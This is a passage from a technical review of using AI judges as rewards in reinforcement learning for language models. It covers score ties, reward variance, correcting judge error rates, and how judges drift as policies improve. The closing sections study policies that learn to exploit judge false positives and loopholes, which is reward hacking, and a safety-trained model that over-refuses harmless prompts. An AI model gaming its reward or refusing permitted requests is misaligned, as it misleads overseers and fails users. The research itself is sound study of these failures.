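A judge can make few errors, none of which the policy can exploit, and still slow down training. If it gives every response in a group the same score, each score equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and those rollouts contribute nothing to the policy gradient. On this view, a developer should also check how well a judge separates the responses that the policy currently writes.

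### Ties in a group

Suppose four essays deserve scores of 7.6, 7.9, 8.1 and 8.4 out of 10. A judge that rounds to the nearest whole number gives all four an 8. It is never off by more than 0.4, but four equal scores produce no update. A second judge gives decimal scores with random errors of standard deviation 1. Its typical error is more than three times as large, but its scores correlate with the true ones at about 0.28, so over many groups the better essays become more likely.

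With pass/fail verdicts, the frequency of ties depends on how many responses the judge accepts. If it accepts each response to a prompt independently with probability $q$, all eight responses in a group get the same verdict with probability $q^8 + (1-q)^8$. This is under 1 percent when $q$ is 0.5, 43 percent when it is 0.9, and 92 percent when it is 0.99. A tie wastes computing power, and if the responses differ in quality, it also loses information about which are better.

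Judges that score in whole numbers often produce ties. On a benchmark of research ideas in *IdeaReward* (2026), language models limited to integer ratings often had tie rates above 40 to 60 percent, while reward models with decimal scores tied far less. Ties also remove the judge's effect on the ranking when its score is only part of the reward. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) combines a judge's score for a model's reasoning with a check of whether the reasoning leads to a successful result. It proves that if the judge gives every response in a group the same score, the combined reward ranks them exactly as the check alone would.

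### Why low reward variance flattens the objective

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents the theoretical case. It defines a reward model's accuracy as the share of response pairs that the model ranks correctly, and its *reward variance* as the variance of its scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. Reward variance depends on how far apart the scores are, while accuracy depends only on their order. Reward variance is different from the variance of the gradient estimate, which should be low.

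The connection to learning speed follows from the policy-gradient formula. Subtracting the mean reward as a baseline and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives, for one prompt,

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r]\big\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(r)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\|^2}$$

If the responses the policy is likely to write all score about the same, the gradient is small. The objective is then flat, meaning that small changes to the policy barely change its expected reward.

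Razin and colleagues also show that the higher-order derivatives are small, so a gradient that starts small cannot grow quickly. They prove in their first theorem that raising the expected reward on a prompt by a fixed amount takes at least a time proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the initial reward variance averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time. The bound holds for both the true reward and the reward used in training.

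The second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it fast. The accurate model ranks every response correctly but gives nearly equal scores to all the responses the policy is likely to produce. Training is fast with the inaccurate model because it scores one good response much higher than the rest, even though it can misrank nearly everything else. The third theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the policy, because a model that separates one policy's likely responses may not separate another's.

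All three theorems assume exact gradients and a vanishingly small learning rate, so they do not account for sampling noise or judge noise. The first applies to any policy that chooses its tokens through a softmax, as language models do. The other two assume that every complete response has its own adjustable parameter, which is not true of a language model. Rewards must also lie in a fixed range, because otherwise multiplying every score by a constant would change the variance.

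The theorems also describe the plain expected reward, without GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. That division enlarges small differences, so it can undo much of the harm when a judge compresses its scores. But it cannot restore a difference that the judge has rounded away, and it also enlarges any noise in the judge's scores.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory by training the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia with RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation. A strong reward model served as the true reward. They compared it with five weaker reward models and a compressed version of the true reward, which kept every ranking but moved the scores closer together. All seven were on a common scale.

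The compressed reward had a variance of 0.111, compared with 0.256 for the original and 0.314 to 0.630 for the weaker reward models. The weaker models ranked only 59 to 66 percent of the policy's response pairs correctly, but training with them raised the true reward much faster than training with the compressed reward. In the first couple of passes through the data, training with a weaker model could even work better than training with the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was higher, at 0.94.

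These correlations cover only the five weaker models and the compressed reward, which was built to be accurate and slow, so the negative figure for accuracy is partly due to the design. The weaker models' early lead also did not last in longer runs, where the true reward levelled off sooner with them and sometimes fell. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score for every policy, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise correspondingly. None of these experiments used a generative judge.

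### True/false verdicts and ratings

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from real judges in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. They used GRPO with groups of eight responses to train two Qwen models, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, to answer medical and scientific questions. A judge checked each response against a rubric, one criterion at a time, and returned either a true/false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10. The judge was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-20B in others. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the trained policies.

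Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings and the share of uniform groups in seven. Policies trained with ratings scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons. The largest gain was from 0.557 to 0.589, and many of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

The benefit of ratings depended on the judge. With GPT-OSS-20B, ratings gave better policies than true/false verdicts in seven of eight comparisons, although they agreed less often with a consensus of three stronger models. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, ratings agreed better with the consensus in three of four settings but gave better policies in only three of eight comparisons. As Razin and colleagues predict, the more accurate format did not always give better policies. But Zhang and colleagues give partial credit for near misses when they score ratings, so the two accuracy figures are not strictly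 comparable. Ratings produced fewer ties with both judges, so fewer ties cannot explain why ratings gave consistently better results with only one of them.

Uniform groups were rare to begin with because the reward summed several criteria. With true/false verdicts, 26 to 38 percent of pairs tied, but only 3 to 8 percent of groups were uniform. Two other changes to the judge raised the share of uniform groups much further, with different consequences.

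When the smaller judge checked all the criteria in a single call for the 1.7-billion-parameter policy's science answers, the share of uniform groups, in which every response gets the same score, rose from 2.6 to 33.8 percent. The policy's scores on two science tests fell from 0.558 to 0.547 and from 0.516 to 0.494. Single-call judging was also usually less accurate, so ties may not be the only cause of the lower scores.

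The other change was to ask for a verdict without an explanation. With GPT-OSS-20B judging the same policy's medical answers, uniform groups rose from 6.2 to 38.8 percent. About a third of the useful groups disappeared, but the test scores barely changed, from 0.261 and 0.321 to 0.262 and 0.323. Perhaps the differences within the lost groups mostly did not reflect quality. Zhang and colleagues recorded ties only in the first 80 steps of one run per setting, so the gap in ties may also have closed later. Either way, the number of tied groups shows how many rollouts went unused and does not predict how good the policy will be.

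### A safety judge's probability as the reward

A developer can also keep the same judge and use the probability behind its yes/no decision as the reward. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) did this in *Jev-as-a-Reward* with Jev, a commercial safety judge that returns the probability of a label instead of text. On harmful prompts, the reward was one minus the probability that the response was harmful. The yes/no version gave a reward of 1 if that probability was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. On other prompts, both versions rewarded the policy for not refusing.

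They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO for 300 steps, again in groups of eight. The table shows the results of two runs per setting. Attack success is the share of harmful requests in the HarmBench test that the final policy fulfilled. The win rate measures how often its answers to ordinary instructions were preferred to the untrained model's, so 50 percent means no change.

| Reward | Harmful-prompt groups with no signal | Attack success | Win rate |
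|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 28.7% | 50% |
| Yes/no decision | 92%, 92% | 16.3%, 16.7% | 28%, 34% |
| Probability | 75%, 70% | 4.0%, 15.3% | 23%, 34% |
| Probability, with helpfulness term | 75%, 67% | 1.7%, 3.3% | 59%, 53% |

Using the judge's probability as the reward, instead of its yes/no decision, left three to four times as many groups with a signal. In those groups, the rewards had a standard deviation of about 0.06, compared with 0.41 for the yes/no decision. GRPO removes this difference in scale when it divides by the standard deviation, so the number of usable groups probably mattered more.

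With the yes/no reward, the share of responses that Jev confidently passed but one reference classifier judged harmful also rose, from 2.4 to 3.9 percent in one run and from 2.0 to 3.7 percent in the other. With the probability reward, this share fell in both corresponding runs. Attack success fell with both rewards, so benchmark results alone would have hidden the problem.

Both rewards made the policy less helpful. On harmless prompts, any answer that was not a refusal earned nearly full reward, however poor it was. Lee, Moon and colleagues therefore added a helpfulness term on those prompts, the judge's expected rating on a five-level scale. With this term, Llama beat its untrained version, but Qwen2.5-7B recovered only partly. Qwen's win rates under the two rewards rose from 17 and 20 percent to 44 and 47 percent. It still refused 70 and 27 percent of a set of harmless prompts that look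 risky, compared with 18 percent before training.

With only two runs per setting, the gap in attack success between the probability and the yes/no decision is uncertain. In one yes/no run, attack success rose from 7.0 percent at step 200 to 16.7 percent at step 300. The probability also measures how sure the judge is that a response is harmful, not how harmful it is, so a clearly rude reply could score worse than a subtle but dangerous one.

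### Getting finer scores from the same judge

Suppose a judge would accept four responses with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.65. The table shows each response's advantage under five kinds of reward. The averaged and noisy columns each show one possible draw.

| Response | Yes/no | Probability | Average of four verdicts | Rank | Yes/no plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.95) | 0 | +1.18 | +0.90 | +2.00 | +0.37 |
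| B (0.90) | 0 | +0.78 | +0.90 | +0.67 | −1.10 |
| C (0.70) | 0 | −0.78 | −0.30 | −0.67 | +1.46 |
| D (0.65) | 0 | −1.18 | −1.51 | −2.00 | −0.73 |

Reading a judge's token probabilities takes only one call. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves that a probability-weighted score can separate responses that have the same most likely score. For example, 7 may be the most likely score for two responses, with 8 the next most likely for one and 6 for the other.

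Using a judge's probabilities instead of its written verdicts can make its scores more accurate as well as finer. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3 on two data sets labelled by GPT-4o. In all eight cases, comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" matched the labels better than letting the model write its verdict. A probe, a small classifier trained on the judge's internal activations, did better still. When used as a reward, the probability from a probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter judge raised a policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643, while the written verdicts of an 8-billion-parameter judge raised it to 0.594. The probe was both finer and more accurate, so the result does not show which property helped. Building a probe also requires access to the judge's activations, which commercial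 services rarely allow.

Averaging repeated verdicts works with any judge. Averaging four pass/fail verdicts on a response gives five possible scores instead of two and reduces the noise, but it takes four calls to the judge. Adding up scores on the separate criteria of a rubric also increases the number of possible scores, though a criterion that every response meets doesn't help distinguish them.

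Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, propose Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO), which uses only the order of the scores. It gives the best response in a group an advantage of +2 and the worst −2, and spaces the others evenly between them. They argue that reward models' rankings are more reliable than the distances between their scores, because the models are trained on comparisons. Using trained reward models and Qwen3-8B, they compared GOPO with GRPO at equal numbers of training steps. GPT-5 rated the GOPO summaries better 52 to 61 percent of the time and the GOPO chat responses better 46 to 59 percent of the time. GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps.

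Some of that speed may come from larger updates. In a group of eight, GOPO's squared advantages average 1.71, compared with 1 for GRPO, and the researchers report that the policy moves away from its starting point faster. Ranking also gives a trivial difference the same weight as a large one, and it cannot break ties. If a judge scores all eight responses equally, any order the program assigns is arbitrary, which makes the update arbitrary too.

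Asking the judge to rank the whole group avoids most ties. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) compared two judges. The stronger judge's scores tied in about half of all pairs, but its rankings tied in only 2.7 percent. It gave so many items a 0 or a 9 that its scores were less accurate than the weaker judge's, although its rankings were more accurate. For items of nearly equal quality, however, accuracy was close to chance in every format, so the judge was probably guessing in many of the pairs where ranking broke a tie.

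### Adding random noise

The last column of the table follows *ReDit* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which adds a small random number to each reward, typically with a standard deviation of about 0.03. The rewards came from rules that check mathematical answers and formats, not from an AI judge. After 9,000 steps, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 52.6 percent on the MATH test set with the noise and 48.0 percent without it. On the easier GSM8K, it scored 90.8 percent with the noise and 89.1 percent without it. Runs with noise reached the final accuracy of the ordinary runs in about 1,000 steps. Llama and Mistral models also improved with the noise.

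Wei, Yu and colleagues use Razin and colleagues' theorem to explain the gains, arguing that noise increases reward variance. But the theorem concerns differences between the rewards of different responses. Like judge noise, the added noise has a mean of zero and leaves the expected gradient unchanged, as *ReDit* itself proves, so the objective is just as flat as before. The theorem also gives only a minimum training time, so lowering that minimum would not prove that training gets faster.

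With GRPO, the noise mainly affects tied groups. If half the responses in a group are right, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, and noise of 0.03 hardly matters. In a tied group, dividing by the standard deviation turns the noise into full-sized advantages, so the update is random with a mean of zero, when without noise it would be exactly zero. In the table, the update favours C over A, though the judge's confidence in A is much higher.

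The gains must then have another cause. Random updates might stop the policy from repeating the same answer. They might also steady the optimizer, which sets its step size from recent gradients and can take too large a step when a large gradient follows many small ones. Adding noise worked better than limiting the gradient's length or replacing tied groups with new ones, but no experiment distinguished between these explanations. The noise made no visible difference when a reward model supplied continuous scores, and too much of it reduced accuracy. Adding noise is unlikely to help when a judge's scores already vary between calls.

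Noise added before rounding can preserve information that rounding would otherwise remove. Audio engineers use this technique, called dithering, when they digitize sound. Sampling a judge's verdicts has a similar effect. The judge accepts response A on 95 percent of calls and response D on 65 percent, so A's average reward over many calls is higher. At temperature 0 the judge would accept both every time, and noise added afterwards could not restore the difference.

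### Telling real differences from noise

A large spread of scores may itself be noise. A judge that accepts four of eight responses may always accept those four, or it may accept each of the eight on half of all calls, and one verdict per response looks the same in both cases. If $q$ is the probability that the judge accepts a given response, the variance of a single verdict is

$$\mathrm{Var}(v) = \mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]$$

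The first term comes from stable differences between responses and the second from judge noise. *RAR^2* (2026), by Tencent's Hunyuan team and university researchers, estimates both by judging each response several times. Averaging shrinks only the noise, so if stable differences make up a fifth of the variance of a single verdict, they make up half the variance of an average of four.

The method keeps a rubric criterion in a group's reward only if it is sufficiently likely that stable differences between responses make up at least half of the variance in the averaged verdicts. The researchers tested it with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge and groups of 16 responses. During training on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the judge's verdicts were unstable on more than 40 percent of the criteria.

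A 4-billion-parameter policy scored an average of 30.6 across five test sets when the reward averaged repeated verdicts on every criterion. It scored 32.1 with a method that favours criteria on which the responses differ, and 33.7 with the stability filter, which also checks that those differences are repeatable. For a 30-billion-parameter policy, the corresponding scores were 43.9, 45.6 and 47.5. Making the judge deterministic was no substitute for the filter, since it made verdicts more stable but lowered agreement with experts by more than 15 percent.

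A developer can make a similar check before training. *Thomson* (2026), a report on continued training of large models, compares the spread of a judge's scores across different responses with their variance when the judge rescores the same response.

Neither check detects a systematic error. A judge that reliably prefers long answers produces a large, stable spread of scores, which the filter would keep. Detecting such an error requires an outside measure of quality. *CogEvol* (2026), which generates educational web pages, rewrote its judge's prompts because the scores bunched at the top of a five-point scale, then compared the new scores with human ratings of 128 pages. One rule in the new scoring gave 18 pages a zero. The human rater scored 13 of them above zero, but the 18 averaged only 0.32 out of 5, so the rule identified bad pages, though it was slightly too harsh.

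## Whether known error rates can be corrected in the gradient

If a developer knows how often a pass/fail judge accepts bad responses and rejects good ones, they can use simple arithmetic to turn its verdicts into a reward that equals the true reward on average. This correction works only if the errors are random, and it increases the variance of the reward.

### Subtracting the false positive rate and dividing by *J*

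A judge with random errors accepts a bad response with probability $f_+$ and a good one with probability $1 - f_-$, which equals $f_+ + J$. If the true reward $r^*$ is 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one, the mean verdict is $f_+ + J r^*$. Solving for $r^*$ gives the corrected reward

$$\hat r = \frac{v - f_+}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat r \mid r^*] = \frac{f_+ + J r^* - f_+}{J} = r^*$$

where $v$ is the verdict. Dividing by $J$ multiplies the variance by $1/J^2$. The noise variance is $f_-(1-f_-)/J^2$ for a good response and $f_+(1-f_+)/J^2$ for a bad one. The table compares two judges that make both kinds of error equally often.

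| | *J* = 0.8 (10% errors each way) | *J* = 0.2 (40% errors each way) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected reward if accepted | 1.125 | 3 |
| Corrected reward if rejected | −0.125 | −2 |
| Average for a good response | 1 | 1 |
| Noise variance | 0.14 | 6 |
| Total variance if half the responses are good | 0.39 | 6.25 |

With a perfect judge the total variance would be 0.25, so reaching the same precision with these judges takes about 1.6 and 25 times as many rollouts. Leaving the reward uncorrected would take just as many, because dividing by $J$ enlarges the signal and the noise by the same factor.

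Natarajan and colleagues used this correction in 2013 to train classifiers on mislabelled data. Wang, Liu and Li applied it to reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018). They also covered rewards with more than two levels, using a table that gives the probability of observing each possible reward for each true reward. For a judge that rates from 1 to 10, the developer has to estimate all 100 entries in the table. Using fewer levels makes the table easier to estimate but discards detail in the scores.

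### A change of size, not direction

Random errors at fixed rates do not change the direction of the expected gradient. If the algorithm does not divide by the group's standard deviation, the errors only multiply the expected gradient by $J$, which slows learning. When the same rates apply to every prompt, the correction only multiplies the gradient by $1/J$. A higher learning rate would have the same effect, and optimizers such as AdamW largely cancel changes of scale.

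The correction can still matter if training includes a KL penalty. Judge errors shrink the reward part of the gradient but not the penalty, so the policy stays closer to the reference model than the developer intended. Dividing by $J$ restores the balance. The correction can also matter if $J$ differs between prompts, because uncorrected training then gives less weight to prompts that the judge scores less accurately. Correcting this requires separate error rates for different prompts.

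### Why GRPO cancels the correction

The correction only shifts and rescales the verdicts, and GRPO's standardization removes both changes. If a judge with a $J$ of 0.2 accepts two of eight responses, the raw verdicts give advantages of +1.73 for the accepted responses and −0.58 for the rejected ones. Replacing 1 and 0 with the corrected rewards 3 and −2 leaves these advantages unchanged.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) offers two solutions. One is to use Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation. The other is to divide by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation, calculated from the variance of the corrected rewards minus the variance that judge errors are expected to add.

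The estimate can be poor in a small group. The experiments used groups of five, with a false positive rate of 20 percent and a false negative rate of 10 percent. If the judge accepts one of the five responses, ordinary GRPO gives that response an advantage of 2, and the new divisor doubles it to 4. But the acceptance may well be a mistake, because a judge with that false positive rate would accept one response in five on average even if all five were wrong.

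### Gains with simulated errors

To test the correction, El Mansouri and colleagues trained small models on mathematics with Dr. GRPO, flipping the results of a reliable answer checker at known rates. They trained for ten passes through the data, with a KL penalty but no PPO-style clipping. The table shows some of the results. They tested the 1-billion-parameter Llama and the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and the other two models on the harder MATH.

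| Policy | False positive / false negative rate | *J* | Clean rewards | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.7 | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.4 / 0.5 | 0.1 | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.2 / 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.7% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 / 0.5 | 0.1 | 65.7% | 35.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.3 / 0.4 | 0.3 | 52.8% | 52.6% | 53.0% |
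| Qwen3-4B | 0.3 / 0.4 | 0.3 | 52.2% | 24.9% | 31.6% |

Without correction, the errors lowered accuracy by between 0.2 points (Llama-3.2-3B, with a $J$ of 0.3) and 30.7 points (Llama-3.2-1B, with a $J$ of 0.1). The correction raised accuracy in all 16 comparisons, by 0.5 to 15.5 points, but often recovered only a small part of the loss. It also added 4.0 to 7.7 points in short runs with standard PPO clipping.

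These gains may not come from removing errors. The correction used the same pair of error rates for every prompt, so it multiplied every advantage by $1/J$. With AdamW, the optimizer El Mansouri and colleagues used, this is nearly the same as multiplying the KL penalty by $J$. A run with a weaker KL penalty and no correction might have done as well, but they do not report one.

In three settings, Llama-3.2-1B trained with corrected rewards also beat the same model trained with clean rewards, by 2.8 to 5.4 points. The corrected reward has the same average as the clean one but more noise, so removing errors cannot explain the gain. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularization, but the gain could also be due to chance.

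### Gains with real reward models

El Mansouri and colleagues then replaced the simulated judge with trained reward models, counting positive scores as passes and negative ones as failures. The reward models' errors were natural rather than simulated, but the models were not generative judges.

To estimate the error rates, they set aside 20 percent of the training problems, about 1,494 for GSM8K. They left half of the correct solutions unchanged and altered numbers in the rest to make them wrong. One reward model accepted 21.6 percent of the wrong solutions and rejected 32.4 percent of the right ones, while the other accepted 2.0 percent and rejected 39.2 percent. With this many examples, sampling error in $J$ is modest. A more serious problem is that altered solutions may be easier or harder to recognize than the policy's own mistakes, so the false positive rate in training could be quite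 different.

The correction added 2.3 to 6.7 points on GSM8K with Dr. GRPO. On programming problems, where the reward model accepted 53 percent of bad programs, the correction added 0.1 and 1.5 points. With GRPO and the new divisor, it added 2.7 and 2.8 points on GSM8K.

The GRPO experiments also show how much chance can affect these results. In one pair of runs, El Mansouri and colleagues corrected the rewards but kept the ordinary standardization. By their own algebra, this standardization cancels the correction, so the runs should have matched the uncorrected ones. Instead, accuracy fell from 76.5 to 72.8 percent with one reward model and rose from 72.4 to 73.1 percent with the other. The 3.7-point drop probably reflects variation between runs, though they take it as evidence that the new divisor is necessary. Four of the six gains on GSM8K with real reward models are smaller than this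 drop.

### Using only the false negative rate

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the formula above the *backward correction*. This correction needs both error rates and becomes very noisy when $J$ is small. The paper also proposes a *forward correction*, which needs only the false negative rate.

Its logic is easiest to see with a weight of $f_-$ for an accepted response and $f_- - 1$ for a rejected one. The average weights are then

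$$\text{good: } (1-f_-)f_- + f_-(f_- - 1) = 0, \qquad \text{bad: } f_+f_- + (1-f_+)(f_- - 1) = -J$$

On average, these weights leave good responses alone and make bad ones less likely, so the expected gradient is $J$ times the clean gradient. Because the weights are not divided by $J$, a small $J$ does not inflate the variance. Each weight is the verdict minus the constant $1 - f_-$, which acts as a baseline. As with the backward correction, the expected direction was already right without the correction if the errors are random and their rates are the same everywhere.

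Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate during training. A rule-based checker scores the rollouts, and a small language model rechecks about 10 percent of those the checker rejects. Suppose the checker accepts 400 of 1,000 rollouts and the model rechecks 60 of the 600 rejected ones. If the model finds 6 of the 60 correct, about 60 of the 600 are probably correct. If every accepted answer is also correct, there are 460 correct answers and the false negative rate is 60/460, or 13 percent.

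This takes only 60 model calls, but the estimate depends on the small model's accuracy. If the model also wrongly accepted 5 percent of the 54 bad answers in the sample, the estimate would rise to about 18 percent. With an AI judge in place of the rules, many accepted responses could be wrong, so the developer would need to check some of those too.

Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction, when simulated false negatives depended on the answer's format. With real checkers, Cai and colleagues' corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rule-based reward. Instead of estimating a rate, a developer can also use the small model to fix individual rewards, as *TinyV* (2025) does by consulting a small verifier whenever the rules reject an answer. Gupta and Joshi report that it gained 2.6 to 2.8 points, with 6 percent more time per training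 step. So there is little sign that estimating a rate works better than fixing individual rewards.

### Giving less weight to lopsided groups

Another approach leaves the rewards unchanged and gives less weight to groups in which a single error could do the most damage. Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) call their version S-GRPO in *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting*. They were mainly concerned with right answers reached by faulty reasoning and wrong answers that follow mostly sound reasoning.

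They assume that each reward is flipped with probability $p$, whether the response is good or bad. If a share $\bar r$ of the group is accepted, the estimated share of good responses is $t = (\bar r - p)/(1 - 2p)$, limited to the range from 0 to 1. S-GRPO multiplies the group's GRPO advantages by

$$w = (1-2p)\sqrt{\frac{t(1-t)}{\bar r(1-\bar r)}}$$

which minimizes the expected squared difference from the true advantages under this model. The table gives the weights for a group of eight.

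| Accepted responses | *p* = 0.10 | *p* = 0.15 | *p* = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

At $p = 0.15$, S-GRPO makes no update when the judge accepts only one of eight responses. This removes some false positives, but it also removes rare successes on hard problems. If all eight responses are wrong and the judge accepts each with 15 percent probability, 38 percent of groups contain exactly one false positive and are skipped. Another 34 percent contain two or more, and most of these still produce an update.

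With 20 percent of rewards flipped at random, ordinary GRPO learned nothing in the first 100 steps, while S-GRPO kept improving. Flips at this rate leave $J$ at 0.6, which should only slow GRPO down, so it might have learned in a longer run.

Without injected errors, S-GRPO averaged 56.0 percent on four mathematics benchmarks with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 51.5 percent for GRPO. The scores were 49.7 and 46.3 percent for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 9.8 and 8.3 percent for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Each score is an average over the run's three best checkpoints. Shen and colleagues set $p$ by hand instead of measuring it, using 0.10 for the largest model and 0.15 for the others. Higher values of $p$ make updates smaller and fewer, so it may work partly as an ordinary tuning parameter.

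### When the error rates vary

All of these methods assume that error rates depend only on whether a response is good, but the rates can also differ greatly between prompts. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model verifier that, without reference answers, rejected 49.0 percent of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 percent of those to the easiest quarter. If its false positive rate were 10 percent on both, $J$ would be 0.41 on the hard problems and 0.89 on the easy ones. Uncorrected training would then give the hard problems less than half the weight of the easy ones, and dividing by a single average $J$ would not change that imbalance.

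Estimating an error rate for every prompt would require many labelled responses to each. El Mansouri and colleagues leave prompt-dependent error rates to future work.

Wrong answer keys are an extreme case. $J$ can be 1 on a problem with a correct key, but a wrong key makes the checker reject every right answer, so $J$ is zero or negative and the update can point the wrong way. A correction based on the average error rate enlarges these updates along with the good ones. Zhu and Kang found that even with the true noise rates, the forward correction failed on wrong labels that matched the model's own mistakes. It also failed on natural errors in a data set of database queries, where the resulting models scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on repaired labels.

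Errors may also cluster within a group. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) analysed 24,998 groups of eight mathematics answers scored by a rule-based checker, without training a policy, and reports a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group. By Xin's calculation, eight answers carry as much information about the checker's errors as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was near zero for answers with units and 0.69 for those with square roots. Xin notes that differences in difficulty between prompts could produce the same pattern even if errors were independent within each prompt. Xin also computed the correlation from the checker's verdicts without human labels, so it may partly reflect how right and wrong answers cluster.

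Milder violations may matter less. *When Are Finite-Sample Certificates Non-Vacuous for Verifier-Guided RLVR?* (2026) tested a noise-correction method under five error patterns. Accuracy was 72.4 percent with symmetric errors, 71.6 percent when errors depended on confidence, and 71.3 percent when two verifiers made correlated errors.

Error rates could also change as the policy improves during training. In tests outside reinforcement learning, the verifier that struggled with hard problems accepted 32 percent of wrong answers from weak models and 83 percent from strong ones. If a similar shift happened during training and the false negative rate stayed at 10 percent, $J$ would fall from 0.58 to 0.07. A correction still dividing by 0.58 would then recover only 12 percent of the intended signal. If the false negative rate were above 17 percent, $J$ would become negative, and the outdated correction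 would push the policy towards wrong answers.

Gupta and Joshi found no test of the forward, backward or noise-corrected GRPO methods against false positives that the policy can trigger, and the formulas give little reason to expect protection. With both error rates at 10 percent, the backward correction assigns a reward of 1.125 to every accepted response, including a wrong one that contains the trigger. S-GRPO gives its highest weight to evenly split groups, which are common when half of the policy's responses use the trigger and the judge rejects the rest. Rechecking only the rejected responses, as Cai and colleagues do, would miss every wrong response that contains the trigger, because the judge accepts them all.

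## Whether stronger judges, reasoning judges and self-judging stay reliable as the policy changes

A judge's error rates depend on the responses it scores. Developers usually measure these rates once, on a fixed set of responses, but training then makes the policy's responses less like those in the set.

Suppose a judge catches 90 percent of obvious slips and 20 percent of subtle ones. If four in five of a policy's wrong answers contain an obvious slip and the rest contain a subtle one, the judge rejects 76 percent of wrong answers. Training makes accepted responses more likely, so obvious slips decline faster than subtle ones. Once subtle slips make up four in five of the remaining wrong answers, the same judge rejects only 34 percent of them. Retesting the judge on the original responses would still give 76 percent.

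This shift happens because a policy makes fewer easy-to-spot mistakes as it gets better at a task, and because training reinforces whichever mistakes the judge rewards.

### Better models make less visible mistakes

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured the first of these effects by having 15 models solve problems and then judge one another's solutions without an answer key. The decline in error detection mentioned earlier comes from these tests. When judging mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems on which every model had made at least one mistake, so harder problems do not explain the drop.

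Weak and strong models made different kinds of mistakes. Weak models' solutions often contained contradictions that a judge could catch. When a strong model overlooked a case early on, its later steps were usually consistent with that oversight, so the solution read well but reached the wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues had another language model look for surface errors, and it found fewer of them when the solver was stronger.

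Stronger judges helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where judging accuracy rose almost linearly with the judge's own problem-solving ability. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. One reason is that judges tend to work out their own answer and compare. When judges wrongly rejected correct answers to hard problems, 39 percent of the rejections involved a mistake in the judge's own solution. On strong models' answers, GPT-4o was little more useful as a filter than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B.

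These results come from real AI judges, but outside training. They compare different models, and no single policy improves from Llama-3.1-8B's level to Qwen3-32B's in an ordinary run, so the drop within a run could be much smaller. It could also be larger, because none of these models had learned from the judge's verdicts which mistakes the judge misses. Gupta and Joshi treat the decline as a hypothesis for judges given a reference answer.

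### What judges did during training

A judge can stay accurate for at least a short run. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps with a judge's probability as the reward and checked all 25,600 rollouts against an answer key withheld from the judge. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout, and the group baseline removes a constant shortfall of this kind. A second judge, built on the same model but with its probability read in the ordinary way, stayed 9 to 13 points too low. Neither judge began to overrate the policy, but 100 steps is a short test. The fine-tuned mathematics judge that Huang and colleagues studied looked sound for about 450 steps.

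That judge posed a puzzle, because it was more accurate than the off-the-shelf model it came from, yet only the fine-tuned version was exploited. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer an explanation. A policy can learn a loophole only if it sometimes produces the loophole and the judge sometimes rewards it, so they define a loophole's *exposure* as

$$N \times \hat p \times f_+$$

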